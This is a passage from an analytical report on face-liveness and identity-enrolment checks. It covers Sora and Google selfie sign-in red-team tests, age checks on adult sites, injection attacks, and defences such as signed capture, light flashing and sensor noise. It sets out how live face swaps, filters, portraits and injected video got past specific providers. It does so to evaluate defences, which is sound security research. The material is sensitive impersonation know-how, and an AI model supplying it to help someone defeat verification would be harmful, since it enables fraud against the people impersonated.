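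Colman writes that the team repeated the test with multiple identities but doesn't say how many. Five successes out of five would be consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 48%, while twenty out of twenty would raise that lower limit to 83%. Even the lower rate would be a serious failure.

Colman also reports that Reality Defender's own detector flagged every fake with more than 95% confidence. There is no matching figure for genuine recordings, and a detector that flagged every recording would have done just as well on this test. The company also made the fakes itself, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector would handle fakes from other software.

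OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) explains that the company tried to block depictions of public figures, except those who had enrolled. An impostor who enrolled a celebrity's face might therefore have lifted the block on that celebrity. OpenAI also let each enrolled user decide who could use their likeness and see every video that included it, even other people's drafts. The impostor would have had these controls instead of the real person.

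An OpenAI spokesperson told TIME magazine that the researchers had built a sophisticated deepfake system and that the company was continually strengthening Sora against this kind of misuse (Ostrovsky, 2025, *OpenAI’s Sora Underscores the Growing Threat of Deepfakes*). In that reply, the spokesperson did not dispute the result or name any change to the check. Colman told the magazine that off-the-shelf tools were enough and that a smart 10th grader could figure them out. The two sides disagree about how many people could have done this, and a test by specialists can't settle it. Colman's own post mentions a cloned voice and professional video backgrounds, which suggests the work took more care than the remark about the 10th grader implies.

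OpenAI later added a second way to put real faces into videos. *Creating with Sora safely*, which the company published on March 23, 2026, says that users could upload photos of family and friends after attesting that those people had consented. OpenAI set stricter limits on these videos than on characters, but it relied on the uploader's word for consent, so someone with a stranger's photo no longer needed a face swap to attempt a video of them.

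The next day, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and save computing resources, and a spokesperson quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited growing demand for computing. Neither reason concerns impersonation, so the closure is not evidence that the check failed in practice. According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the app closed on April 26, and the version for outside developers was scheduled to end on September 24.

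### Google's selfie video

Google stores a face for a different purpose, to let a user back into an account. *Introducing selfie for sign-in* (Gronberg and Forszt, 2026) announced the feature on July 23, 2026. Users make a few guided head movements at enrolment and record a second video if they later have trouble signing in. The second recording requires a specific action, such as turning the head, according to Google's help page *Take, manage & use a selfie video*.

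Gronberg and Forszt, product managers at Google, write that multiple layers of security help prevent impersonation with fake photos and videos. Their examples are the comparison with the saved selfie, the movement check, and Google's standard screening for suspicious sign-ins. All three apply at sign-in. At enrolment there is no saved selfie to compare with, so the movement check is the only one of these layers that examines the face. Google may also run enrolment checks that it does not describe.

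Reality Defender tested the enrolment stage. According to Khambholia, in *Red-teaming Google’s new selfie video sign-in proves liveness is not enough*, a tester used an account the company owned and moved their head as instructed while commercially available software replaced their face with another person's. In both attempts, made on one laptop, Google accepted the swapped face and stored it as the account's reference.

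Two successes out of two are consistent with any true success rate from about 16% upwards. Khambholia, an engineer at the company, acknowledges that the test does not establish a rate for other accounts, devices, browsers or regions. The post is more careful than Colman's and says that the team did not take over or recover anyone else's account, defeat every risk signal that Google may use, or establish whether a different operator could later use the same synthetic face to get back into the test account.

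The weakness is of limited use to an intruder. Google does not let users add a selfie video while they are locked out or recovering an account, so an intruder would already have to be signed in and could simply enrol their own face. A swapped face would mainly help them hide, because Google would hold a video of somebody else. The test showed that Google can end up with a reference video of a person who was never in front of the camera. ID Tech Wire's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test* points out that the account may then tie future recovery to that face instead of the owner's.

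A more dangerous attack would use a face swap of the real owner at sign-in. Comparing a good swap with the saved selfie would offer weak protection, and the enrolment test suggests that head movements might not help much either. But Google may check the video more strictly at sign-in, and its screening could block a suspicious attempt whatever the face looks like. Reality Defender did not test this attack. Google excludes work accounts, children's accounts and members of its Advanced Protection Program from the feature, so they are not exposed to the attack.

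Neither Khambholia nor ID Tech Wire reports a reply from Google, and the company did not withdraw the feature. Landymore (2026), in *Google Now Asking For Users' Video Selfies to Verify Their Identities*, reports that in September Google began inviting users on its home page to set up a selfie. Landymore also found a disclaimer on the setup page that the video would help determine whether the user is old enough for certain Google services. That would give a child a reason to enrol an adult's face, and if Google accepted a swapped face, it could get the user's age wrong as well.

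### Age checks on adult websites

For *X-rated Compliance Theater*, published in June 2026, researchers at the Politecnico di Milano surveyed 154 popular adult sites. They found age checks on 69 of them when connecting from the United Kingdom, 38 from France, 7 from Germany and 4 from Italy. Estimating age from a selfie was the most common method in all four countries. The researchers tested all ten outside providers that offered it, which the paper identifies only by codes such as VP1.

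The researchers tried six kinds of fake. In two, a person performed live with a face altered by either face-swap software or a filter like those on social media, which can add a beard, age the face or cover it completely. The other four were a still portrait, a 3D model of a face, a videogame character and a prerecorded video of an adult. The researchers counted a provider as beaten if it accepted the fake at least once in the first three attempts.

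Four of the providers asked users to turn their head or change their expression. The other six asked them only to adjust their distance from the camera and then keep still. The table shows how many providers in each group accepted each kind of picture.

| False picture | Asked for a head turn or expression (4) | Asked for a change of distance (6) | All providers (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still portrait | 4 | 0 | 4 |
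| Videogame character | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 3D face model | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Prerecorded video | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Live face swap | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Live face filter | 4 | 5 | 9 |

The four providers that asked for face or head movements were the easiest to fool. They accepted every kind of fake, even a single still portrait, which none of the other six accepted. The requested movements are unlikely to have caused this weakness. The researchers saw no evidence that these four checked for blinking or other natural movement, and they suspect that such checks explain why still pictures failed with the other providers. A provider without such a passive check may be relying entirely on the requested movements.

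The prompts failed for different reasons. VP1 was the only provider that required a head turn. A real head shows more of one cheek and less of the other as it turns, and a flat portrait cannot do that. If VP1 accepted a portrait, it apparently did not properly check that the face stayed visually consistent as it moved. The other three providers asked for a change of expression but used the same prompts every time, so an attacker could prepare for them.

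The six remaining providers did better against pictures with no living person behind them, but five accepted a live filter and four accepted a live swap. Two of the ten providers flash random colours on the user's screen and look for the reflection on the face. Neither accepted a prerecorded video, which cannot reflect colours chosen after it was filmed, but both accepted a live filter and one accepted a live swap.

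Five of the ten providers accepted at least one presentation attack, and all ten accepted at least one injected fake. One provider also offers a check that compares a selfie with the portrait on an identity document. That check detected the injected video that the same company's age check accepted. The company evidently had a way to detect the attack but did not use it, or used it less strictly, for the age check.

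Under the three-attempt rule, a fake that passes only 20% of the time has a 49% chance of getting through at least once, so some of the beaten providers may reject most fakes. A fake that passes 10% of the time would fail all three attempts 73% of the time, so some of the providers that weren't beaten may have been lucky. The table shows which providers could be beaten in a few attempts, which is the right measure for a teenager who can keep trying, but it doesn't give an APCER.

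The results for live filters also do not establish that a provider would mistake a child wearing a filter for an adult. The researchers were adults who had already passed the checks with their own faces, so accepting one of them in a filter shows only that the provider failed to notice the altered picture. The prerecorded videos and still portraits are better evidence of whether a child could pass, because the face on screen would look just as adult whoever held the phone.

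Some websites built their own age check instead of using an outside company's. The researchers found that these checks had no liveness test and accepted every kind of fake they tried. They also cite public reports that people in the United Kingdom got past age checks on Reddit and Discord with videogame characters, so real users have tried at least one of these methods.

### Mobile apps

In the tests so far, a false face reached the check and the software accepted it. Checks inside mobile apps can also fail for other reasons. Firc and colleagues cite *Living a Lie*, the 2024 study of face-recognition libraries, as evidence that deployed systems accepted injected video even when the vendor advertised an active test.

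The project page of *Living a Lie* also compares three designs that the libraries follow, each with a different level of security, and examines how the result of the liveness check reaches the rest of the system. If an attacker can change that result on the way, it doesn't matter how well the software recognises a smile or a head turn. The study's count of flawed libraries therefore measures how well developers built and connected these systems, not how often a convincing fake passes a check that works as intended.

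### Real fraud

All the tests above involved researchers or a security company. Criminals use live fakes too, but the best-documented cases took place on video calls, where the fake had to convince a person. Firc and colleagues cite a February 2024 CNN report of a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call with a deepfake of the company's chief financial officer.

PC Gamer's *AI-assisted hacking group hits targets with a complicated social engineering scam* describes a Google report on a group reportedly based in North Korea. The targets joined what looked like a Zoom call and saw a deepfake of someone they had reason to trust, in one version the chief executive of another cryptocurrency company.

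These cases show that live fakes can deceive people at work, and that a single success can pay for a lot of preparation. They don't measure how well liveness checks perform or show whether an active check would have exposed the fakes, because the victims thought they were in an ordinary meeting and had no reason to ask anyone to turn their head.

Vendors publish much larger numbers. Colman writes that deepfake fraud attempts at financial institutions rose by 2,137% and that the average loss reached $500,000. The increase means attempts became about 22 times as common, but Colman gives neither the period nor the starting number, so the rise could be from 10 attempts to 224 or from 10,000 to 224,000. The count also includes failed attempts and depends on how many were noticed, so better detection would raise it even if criminals did nothing new. The figure appears in a post that ends by inviting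 readers to try the company's product, and it should carry little weight in judging how often enrolment checks fail.

### Genuine movement, someone else's face

VP1's acceptance of a still portrait was the only one of these cases in which no head turned. Better measurement of movement could fix that, but it would have made little difference to Sora or Google, where a living person understood and followed each instruction. It would also have made little difference on the adult websites, where people really moved but used live swaps and filters to change their faces.

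## What can be added when the movement is real and the face is not?

Banks that accept customers remotely usually match the customer's face against an identity document and run a liveness check. A live face swap can pass both, for a reason that Amada, Kakizaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images*, state formally. They treat face matching as a function FV, which takes two pictures and returns Verified or NotVerified, and the liveness check as a function LD, which takes a video and returns Detected or NotDetected. The bank accepts anyone who gets Verified and Detected. Suppose an attacker has a document with the victim's photo x, and software G that turns the photo into a live video G(x). Then

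FV(G(x), x) = Verified, because the face in the video resembles the photo

LD(G(x)) = Detected, because the software can reproduce any movement the bank requests

The second line assumes that the software never fails, though some actions do disrupt a face swap. Still, that line is close to what happened with Sora and Google's selfie video. To stop a live operator, a service needs evidence that does not depend on how the operator moves.

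### Evidence about the camera

Signed capture lets a service verify that a picture has not changed since a particular device took it. A protected chip in the device holds a secret key and uses it to sign the picture. The service checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered a single pixel. Electronic passports use the same method. The issuing state signs the portrait on the chip, so a service can tell whether somebody has replaced it. A face swap sent through a virtual camera would have no valid signature, which makes signed capture the most direct evidence that a picture is unaltered.

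But the signature doesn't prove that a real face was in front of the lens. If an attacker plays the face swap on a laptop screen and films it with an ordinary phone, the phone signs an accurate recording of the screen, and only a passive check could detect the swap. If the app signs the video after receiving it from the operating system, software on a tampered phone can also change the face before the video is signed.

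Services can also use tools from Apple and Google to check whether their app is unmodified and running on an intact phone. Attackers who fully control a phone may still get around these checks. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* cites a 2022 demonstration in which researchers replaced the live camera picture of an identity-verification app on an Android phone they had modified. Websites can check less, because the browser passes along the picture from whichever camera the user selects, and ordinary webcams do not sign their video. This is a problem for CHARCHA, which films users with a webcam.

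Phones can also record how they move, and the same paper tests whether that helps. Its dataset, CanSelfie, contains 375 recordings from 30 people, who each took 10 to 15 selfies with the same Huawei phone while sitting down. A commercial identity-verification app recorded the accelerometer, gyroscope and magnetometer 50 times a second. People typically tilted the phone upright before the picture, held it still for about a second while an animation played, and then tilted it back. A video injected into a phone simulated on a desktop computer would not produce this pattern.

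For the first task, the researchers trained detectors only on genuine selfies and tested them on three simulated attacks. In the first, a phone on a table or mount filmed a photo on another device. In the second, a person held the phone in front of a screen. The third used genuine recordings but shifted the moment of the selfie by 1.5 to 3 seconds, to imitate video that doesn't match the phone's movement. The table shows the share of each that two detectors accepted. QUANT+3-NN accepted the smallest share on average and rejected 2.4% of genuine selfies, while ROCKAD rejected none.

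| Stand-in for an attack | Recordings | QUANT+3-NN | ROCKAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone on a table or mount | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| Phone held in front of a screen | 11 | 18.2% | 63.6% |
| Shifted timing | 18 | 77.8% | 67.8% |
| Average of the three rates | | 32.0% | 43.8% |

The average makes the better detector look stronger than it was, because it gives six easy recordings the same weight as 18 hard ones. QUANT+3-NN accepted 16 of the 35 recordings, or 46%. Even the perfect result on the stationary phone is consistent with a true acceptance rate of up to 39% at the 95% confidence level. All the genuine users held their phones, so an honest person who props the phone up might be mistaken for an attacker.

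The other two tasks tested whether the movement came from a particular user. Given ten earlier selfies, a detector that never rejected the right user also accepted 80% of other people's selfies. A classifier trained on all 30 people did far better. With its threshold set to make both kinds of error equally common, each was 1.07%. With a threshold fixed in advance, it rejected 1.4% of genuine users and accepted 7.0% of impostors. But the classifier had trained on every impostor it was tested on, and each person's selfies all came from one session on the same phone. Only the first task applies to enrollment, because the service has no earlier selfies from the person enrolling.

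The researchers did not test real injected video. They excluded attackers who replace the camera's picture on a phone that they are holding normally, since the motion would be genuine. They also did not compare the motion with the picture. That would be the stronger test, because turning the phone should change the view of the face in a predictable way. An earlier method, FaceLive, did compare them, but *Face Flashing* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) reports that other researchers defeated it with virtual heads built from the victims' public photos. SFake, described by Chen and Xu, makes the phone vibrate and checks whether the blur on the face matches the vibration. All of these checks require a phone, so they would not help a service that uses a laptop's webcam.

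### Evidence from light and sensor noise

Like Hany Farid's flickering-screen test, Face Flashing uses the reflection of light from the user's screen. Tang and colleagues chose light because people smile and turn their heads at very different speeds, so a deadline works poorly for those actions. A face reflects light almost instantly and without any effort from the user, so the check does not have to allow extra time for slow but honest users.

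At the start of a check, the server sends the device a random seed and the number of flashes. The device uses the seed to generate the pictures it flashes, some in one plain colour and others with a brighter area added, and films the face under each. A statistical model then checks the timing, and a neural network checks whether the reflections come from something shaped like a face rather than a flat screen.

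The timing test is strict because a camera reads its picture row by row. To pass, an attacker's equipment would have to recognise the flash, compute the reflection and display it while the camera reads a single row. A camera that reads 1,080 rows in a thirtieth of a second spends about 31 microseconds on each. A program that draws 30 faces a second may take a thousand times longer to draw one.

The prototype was 98.8% accurate overall and 97.3% accurate in the worst conditions. Accuracy combines both kinds of error, so neither the APCER nor the BPCER can be worked out from it. If half the samples were attacks, for instance, 98.8% accuracy could mean an APCER of 2.4% with no genuine users rejected, or a BPCER of 2.4% with no attacks accepted.

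Face Flashing only works if nobody has tampered with the device. Someone who controls it could learn how it generates the flashes and prepare correct reflections in advance. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend the method for cash machines and door locks, and for phones only if trusted hardware protects them. So the light test can't replace evidence about the camera in remote enrolment.

Colour-flashing age checks on adult websites stopped prerecorded video but let through live filters and some live swaps. This is probably because the flashes light the operator's own face, and software that copies everything but the identity may copy some of the colour too. Flashing light can also make honest users look fake, as it did for some in the GOTCHA study.

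Every camera sensor also leaves its own pattern in photos, because some pixels are slightly more sensitive than others. The pattern is invisible in one photo, but software can estimate it by filtering out the scene from many photos and combining what remains. Mukherjee and Mohanty (2025), in *Addressing deepfake issue in selfie-banking through camera-based authentication*, propose that a bank store this pattern when a customer registers. At each login, the bank would compare the new picture's pattern with the stored one and accept a match score of 50 or more.

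Researchers tested three cameras. For each camera, they used a commercial deepfake tool to put the face from one of that camera's photos onto a public video. The fakes passed a simple liveness check that looked for blinking and eye movement, but none reached a score of 50.

| Camera | Genuine picture | Deepfake made from one of its photos |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 101.6 | 45.4 |
| Webcam | 189.2 | 0.4 |
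| Phone | 24,550 | −16,350 |

The laptop fake would have passed with a score about 10% higher. The phone's large negative score is odd and may point to a problem with the measurement, since a picture from an unrelated camera should score near zero. Three fakes are also too few to estimate an error rate.

The test was easy because most of each fake came from a video that somebody else's camera had filmed. In a live swap, the attacker's own camera films everything except the face. At enrolment, the service has no stored pattern, so an attacker would register their own camera along with the stolen face. Sensor noise could be more useful for account recovery, but someone who has lost their phone is probably using a new one. Mukherjee and Mohanty consider it almost impossible to plant a camera's pattern on a fake, although they did not test an attacker who tried. They also note that low resolution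 and compression weaken the method.

### Comparison with a trusted photo

If a service already has a genuine photo of the user, it can do more than ask whether the live face matches. Amada and colleagues look at how the match changes over time. A face-recognition model f turns each picture into a list of numbers that describes the person's identity. For every frame xₜ, their detector computes two differences:

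f(xₜ) − f(photo), which is how far the frame is from the registered photo

f(xₜ₊₁) − f(xₜ), which is how far the identity moved since the last frame

A neural network uses these differences across 64 frames to classify the video as real or fake. Suppose a matcher accepts any distance below 1.0. A real face might stay near 0.5 throughout, while a swap varies between 0.3 and 0.8 because the software draws each frame separately. The matcher would accept every frame of both, but the network would detect the swap from the variation.

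Amada and colleagues trained the detector on KoDF, a Korean collection of deepfakes, and tested it on 40 people it had not seen. It reached an AUC of 0.957, compared with 0.942 for an earlier method that looks only at changes between frames. The photo contributed little in this test. When every version used the same face-recognition model, the AUC was 0.942 without the photo, 0.953 with only the photo comparison and 0.954 with both.

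On three other collections, the AUC fell to 0.759, 0.853 and 0.802. A detector called SBI, which uses no registered photo, did better on the first two and about the same on the third. The new method's main advantage was on blurred video. Under the strongest blur, SBI fell from 0.837 to 0.547, close to guessing, while the new method fell only from 0.758 to 0.715. Blur matters for a bank because attackers choose their own camera and could blur the video on purpose.

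Differences of a few points between these detectors mean little. Amada and colleagues report AUCs of 0.853 and 0.926 in two comparisons that appear to use the same setup on the same collection. Results also depend heavily on which fakes are tested. Another detector, which uses reference pictures, scored 0.961 and 0.972 on two collections but 0.620 on the third. None of these collections contains people following random instructions, so it is unknown whether head turns would make the wandering easier to spot or make real faces wander too.

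The earlier photo must be genuine, as Amada and colleagues assume it is. A passport portrait signed by the issuing state meets this condition. Kimery (2026), in *Login.gov adds mobile driver's licenses as AI fraud reshapes federal identity proofing*, reports a step in this direction: the US government's sign-in service added mobile driver's licences in September 2026 as part of a wider expansion of cryptographic, biometric and device-based defences. Google's selfie video may not meet the condition, because the stored face can itself be a swap. CHARCHA has no earlier photo, so an attacker's swap would appear in its neutral picture as well as in the actions.

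A photo comparison can also fail without a deepfake if the attacker resembles the victim. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that in tests for the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the median system wrongly matched demographically similar people about 11 times as often as random pairs.

### What the standards require and the official tests measure

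ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for presentation attacks, doesn't cover injected video, so a product can pass a test under it and still accept any face swap that arrives through a virtual camera. CEN's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2024), the first edition of the European specification CEN/TS 18099, requires testers to include genuine users as well as injection attacks, so a product can't pass by rejecting everyone. European rules for identity proofing, ETSI TS 119 461, now require independent testing against CEN/TS 18099.

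SIS's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2026), the Swedish edition of the specification, does not cover presentation attacks or evaluate cryptographic mechanisms such as secure chips. A service that relies on signed capture would therefore need a separate assessment of the signing. One worried about live face swaps needs tests for both injection and presentation attacks, because an attacker can inject the swap or show it on a screen. The testers also leave out fakes that a system rejects for poor quality. An international version may follow, since ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* is the ballot text for a proposed standard on the same subject.

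iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* reports that the company's product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and rejected 1.3% of genuine users. This is the best result any vendor discussed here reports for injected video, but iProov chose how to present it, and its strength depends on the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, for example, the true rate of accepting injected video could still be as high as 3%. Chris Allgrove of Ingenium Biometric Laboratories, whose highest-level rating iProov also cites, said in February 2026 that injection detection and its testing were still maturing, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*.

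In July 2025, the US agency NIST revised its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set requirements for services that verify who a user is, to add controls against injection attacks and forged media. The guidelines address attacks that AI tools make easier or more common, rather than treating AI as a separate type of threat. Some requirements don't involve the face. Providers must look for warning signs such as blocklisted internet addresses, assess the privacy risks of their fraud checks, and give people a way to report that someone has impersonated them. The reporting requirement is especially relevant to a video generator, because a person whose face someone else enrolled would otherwise have no account through which to complain.

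iProov (2025) summarises the technical rules. When nobody supervises the session live, a provider must run presentation attack detection and analyse the media for signs of AI generation. Services that use a face for login must also run presentation attack detection, and they need to establish the integrity of the sensor and the device it belongs to. iProov sells products that meet such rules, so its reading may be generous to its own methods, but the emphasis on the sensor fits the argument of Amada and colleagues.

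The most useful public comparison of active and passive checks comes from DHS, which tested commercial products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the six active systems in the liveness phase met the required APCER, but only one of the 12 passive systems did. If the type of check made no difference, the active systems would do at least this well about 8% of the time, so this is only weak evidence that they were better at stopping attacks.

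The best individual results do not settle whether active or passive checks work better. Identy.io's active system accepted no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, exceeding the 5% limit. Idemia's accepted 3.3% of attacks, rejected 4.8% of genuine users and took 23 seconds on average. Paravision's passive system accepted 1.7% of attacks, rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and ran in 2.3 seconds, so asking the user to perform an action evidently isn't necessary to stop most of these attacks.

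Attackers in that phase used photos, displays, masks and other techniques to impersonate people, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. This matches the scope of a presentation attack test, so the results don't give rates for injected face swaps. In September 2026 DHS extended the programme to deepfakes and AI-generated identity documents (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). Newsroom America lists a separate application track for sharing deepfake data.

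### Face robots

A humanoid face robot would defeat most of these additions because it moves in front of a real camera. The phone's signature would be valid, the sensor noise would be authentic, and the person holding the phone would produce normal motion. Coloured light would reflect from the robot's solid face without delay. In 2018, Tang and colleagues judged that such an android was infeasible to build. They excluded it, along with cosmetic surgery and a coerced twin, because even humans would struggle to recognise these attacks.

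In October 2026 Chen and Xu tested three public liveness models on current robots. They used 39 clips of a lip-syncing robot speaking three English sentences, plus a ten-second recording of the same robot under different conditions. They also cropped and compressed 140 genuine videos in the same way as the clips, so that the processing alone would not make the robot look fake. They set each model's threshold to reject 5% of genuine frames from a standard collection.

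| Liveness model | Robot frames accepted, speech clips | Robot frames accepted, separate recording | Genuine frames rejected after the same processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniFASNet | 0% | 0% | 14.1% |
| AENet | 1.8% | 100% | 4.9% |
| MN3 | 81.7% | 100% | 5.5% |

MiniFASNet detected the robot every time but rejected one in seven genuine frames. Its input covers a wide area around the face, which included the robot's neck and cables, so hiding these might help an attacker. AENet's result reversed completely between two recordings of the same robot, which suggests that it responded to the recording conditions as much as to the face.

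The six deepfake detectors in the study were no more dependable. Three flagged at least 96% of the frames from the speech clips. But when Chen and Xu covered everything except the face, three of the six scored the filmed robot as more fake than a computer-generated video of the same robot, the opposite of what a detector that recognised synthesis would do. Heavy compression also reduced the share of frames flagged by one detector, Effort, from 99.9% to 33.2%. Chen and Xu conclude that the detectors catch today's robots because the robots' faces don't look human, and they expect detection to become less reliable as the faces improve.

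They also predict that a robot able to perform the requested actions would pass checks designed to break live deepfakes. They expect checks for signs of life to be harder to fool, because silicone has no blood flow and should not show the faint colour changes of a pulse. They tested neither prediction. Doing so would require filming a robot while it follows a check's instructions.

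## How do action checks compare with enrolment from selfies?

A service can enrol a face in four common ways. It can ask the user to perform random actions, accept an uploaded photo, guide the user through taking selfies in its app, or match a selfie video with a government ID. These methods differ in how strongly they link the face to a person and in how much effort they require from honest users.

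### What each method ties the face to

An uploaded photo doesn't prove that the face in it is the user's, so the service has to rely on the user's word, as with Sora's later photo uploads. Under Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024), people who make AI images of themselves promise that the photos they provide show only them. This promise may help Meta in a dispute with the user, but it doesn't protect a stranger whose photo the user uploaded.

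For a few days in July 2026, Meta's new image generator, Muse Image, let users put any adult with a public Instagram account into an image by tagging the account, without supplying a photo. According to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026), Meta did not notify the people shown, and anyone who objected had to opt out. The talent agency CAA demanded documented consent, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA advised its members to opt out. Meta withdrew the feature on July 10 and conceded that it had "missed the mark" (Meta, 2026).

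Meta's feature for making images of yourself is stricter. Its earlier version, Imagine Me, asked for three selfies from the front, left and right, according to Free Press Journal's *WhatsApp, Facebook, Instagram Users In India Can Now Generate AI Photos*. Agarwal and colleagues describe the same three angles. Meta now calls the feature "Your likeness". The app takes one photo, and users can then upload three more and record their voice, according to Meta's *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*.

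With optional uploads, someone could photograph themselves and then add pictures of a stranger. To prevent this, Meta uses face-matching software to compare the added photos with the live photos from the setup, according to its *AI Verification Terms* (Meta, 2025). CHARCHA needs no such comparison because it has no upload step. Meta's method is quicker, but it depends on the first photo, and the terms describe no test of whether that photo shows a living face or a picture of one. If a stranger's picture got through at the start, the software would approve more pictures of the same stranger.

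Random actions tie the face to a live performer, provided that nobody has altered the video. They do not establish the performer's name.

YouTube ties an enrolled face to the creator's legal identity. Its likeness detection searches newly uploaded videos for the faces of enrolled creators, who can request the removal of fakes. YouTube announced in May 2026 that it would open the feature to all creators over 18, according to Biometric Update's *YouTube broadens biometric likeness protection against AI deepfakes*. To enrol, creators must provide a government ID and a short selfie video, and the name on the ID must match the one on their Google payments profile. YouTube uses the creator's legal name to fill in removal requests. On its help page, YouTube does not mention asking creators to make any movements.

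Meta also has a badge that ties a face to an account. Users record a video selfie, and Meta compares it with the photos already on their profile, according to *Introducing Facebook Verified* (Meta, 2026). This works if the profile photos are genuine. If someone had filled a profile with a stranger's photos, the stranger's face would match instead.

### Which failures each method stops

The table shows what happens when somebody tries to enrol a face wrongly. Neither Meta nor YouTube gives error rates for enrolment in its instructions, so most of the tested results come from similar services. The results for guided selfies come from the six age checks on adult websites that asked users only to change their distance from the camera and keep still.

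| Failure | Uploaded photo | Guided selfies | Selfie video and ID | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded photo | Inferred: accepted | Tested: 0 of 6 age checks accepted a still portrait | Inferred: stopped if the liveness check works | Tested: one age check that required a head turn accepted it |
| Replayed video | Inferred: a photo is enough | Tested: 4 of 6 age checks accepted it | Tested: one document check detected it | Inferred: nearly always stopped if attempts are limited |
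| Live face swap | Inferred: a photo is enough | Tested: 4 of 6 age checks accepted it | Unknown | Tested: Sora and Google accepted it, and the Brno check accepted 2 of 72 |
| Look-alike | Inferred: accepted | Inferred: accepted | Tested: similar people matched about 10 times as often as random ones | Inferred: accepted |
| Person tricked or pressured | Inferred: a photo is enough | Inferred: accepted | Inferred: accepted | Inferred: accepted |
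| False ID | Inferred: no ID to fake | Inferred: no ID to fake | Tested: 1 of 7 document checkers met the security target | Inferred: no ID to fake |

CHARCHA has no published results for any of these failures. Among the age checks, guided selfies probably did better against still portraits because of passive checks. Requested actions have a clear advantage only against replayed video, and only if their order is unpredictable and the software measures the movements properly.

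When someone who resembles an actor enrols their own face in a video generator, accepting it is not an error, because the user has as much right to their face as the actor has to theirs. Any check strict enough to refuse the look-alike would refuse a genuine user, so the service has to deal with any misleading videos when users publish them.

An ID check can wrongly accept a look-alike who uses another person's document. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested a similar case in its Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration, the predecessor of the Rally, with face matchers set to accept 1 in 10,000 random impostors. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, impostors with the same demographic traits as their target succeeded ten times as often, which would be about 1 in 1,000. Someone chosen for their resemblance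 would presumably succeed more often.

In the later Rally, only ten of 16 systems met all the minimum standards for matching a selfie to an ID, and five met the stricter goals, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*.

Software that checks the document is weaker still. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of the seven systems DHS tested on driver's licences and ID cards met the target for rejecting false ones. A false ID is less useful against YouTube than against a bank, because if an impostor put their own portrait on a card with a stranger's name, YouTube would search for the impostor's face. To search for the stranger, the impostor would have to get the stranger's face past both the document check and the selfie video.

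Asking for an ID as well as a selfie video improves security mainly because an impostor must pass both checks. For example, if a live face swap passes the video check 50% of the time, a false ID passes 20% of the time, and the two are independent, an impostor passes both 10% of the time. This benefit disappears when the impostor has the victim's real ID, such as when the victim sent it to a fake employer.

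### A pass shows presence, not consent

Passing an action check shows at most that a person was present and followed the instructions, not what they thought the recording was for. Someone who turns their head and smiles for what they believe is a job application passes as easily as someone who wants to star in a music video. CHARCHA's prompts mention only the movement to make, so they would not alert someone deceived by a third party.

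A service could ask the user to say the purpose of enrolment aloud, for example "I agree that this app may make videos of me". This would warn someone who thought they were applying for a job, but it would not protect someone acting under threat.

Supporters of action checks can reply that a check doesn't have to establish consent, because the service can ask for it separately and let the user withdraw it later. Several services already do this:

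- Meta lets users restrict who can make images of them, for example to themselves or to followers they approve.
- In the Meta AI app, switching off images of yourself deletes the setup photos, according to Meta's *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you*.
- YouTube asks for consent to search for a creator's face, and asks separately whether it may use the face and voice templates to improve its detection models. Creators can withdraw either.
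- When Meta uses a video selfie to return an account to its owner, it asks for a new consent each time, according to Meta's *How are we using facial recognition technology to confirm your identity?*.

The American Medical Association wants something similar for doctors, whose faces appear in fake endorsements. In its May 2026 policy framework, it asks for explicit, specific and revocable consent.

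Separate consent solves the problem of later uses when the person giving consent is the person in the picture. If an impostor has enrolled a face swap, the impostor controls the settings, and the real person has no account from which to withdraw consent. Separate consent therefore still depends on a sound check at enrolment. The check does not replace separate consent either, because a CHARCHA pass verifies only that the person took part, and consent to one Koyal film is poor evidence of consent to later films that reuse the character.

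Withdrawal also has limits. When people opted out of Meta's tagging feature, images others had already made of them stayed up, according to Metricool's *Meta Launches Muse Image*. A service can delete photos and a trained model from its own computers, but it can't delete a video that other people have downloaded.

A person who enrolled willingly may still share control of the matches with others. On YouTube, a channel's managers and editors can review the creator's matches and report videos on the creator's behalf. This is convenient for a professional team, but a creator who falls out with their manager would have reason to check who still has access.

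### Whether action images make better likenesses

Agarwal and colleagues did not test their claim that CHARCHA's seven pictures give better likenesses than the three selfies used by Meta's Imagine Me. Seven pictures may do better simply because there are more of them. The generators also use the pictures differently. CHARCHA trains an add-on for each user, while Imagine Me converts the pictures into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the person's appearance, every time it makes an image. A fair test would train the same generator twice for each person, once on seven plain selfies and once on seven action pictures.

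The choice of reference pictures matters too. Agarwal and colleagues compared the videos with the same pictures they had used for training. A generator trained on plain selfies might score well against those selfies even if it drew the person's smile badly. Photos of each participant taken on another day, with a range of expressions, would be a more neutral reference.

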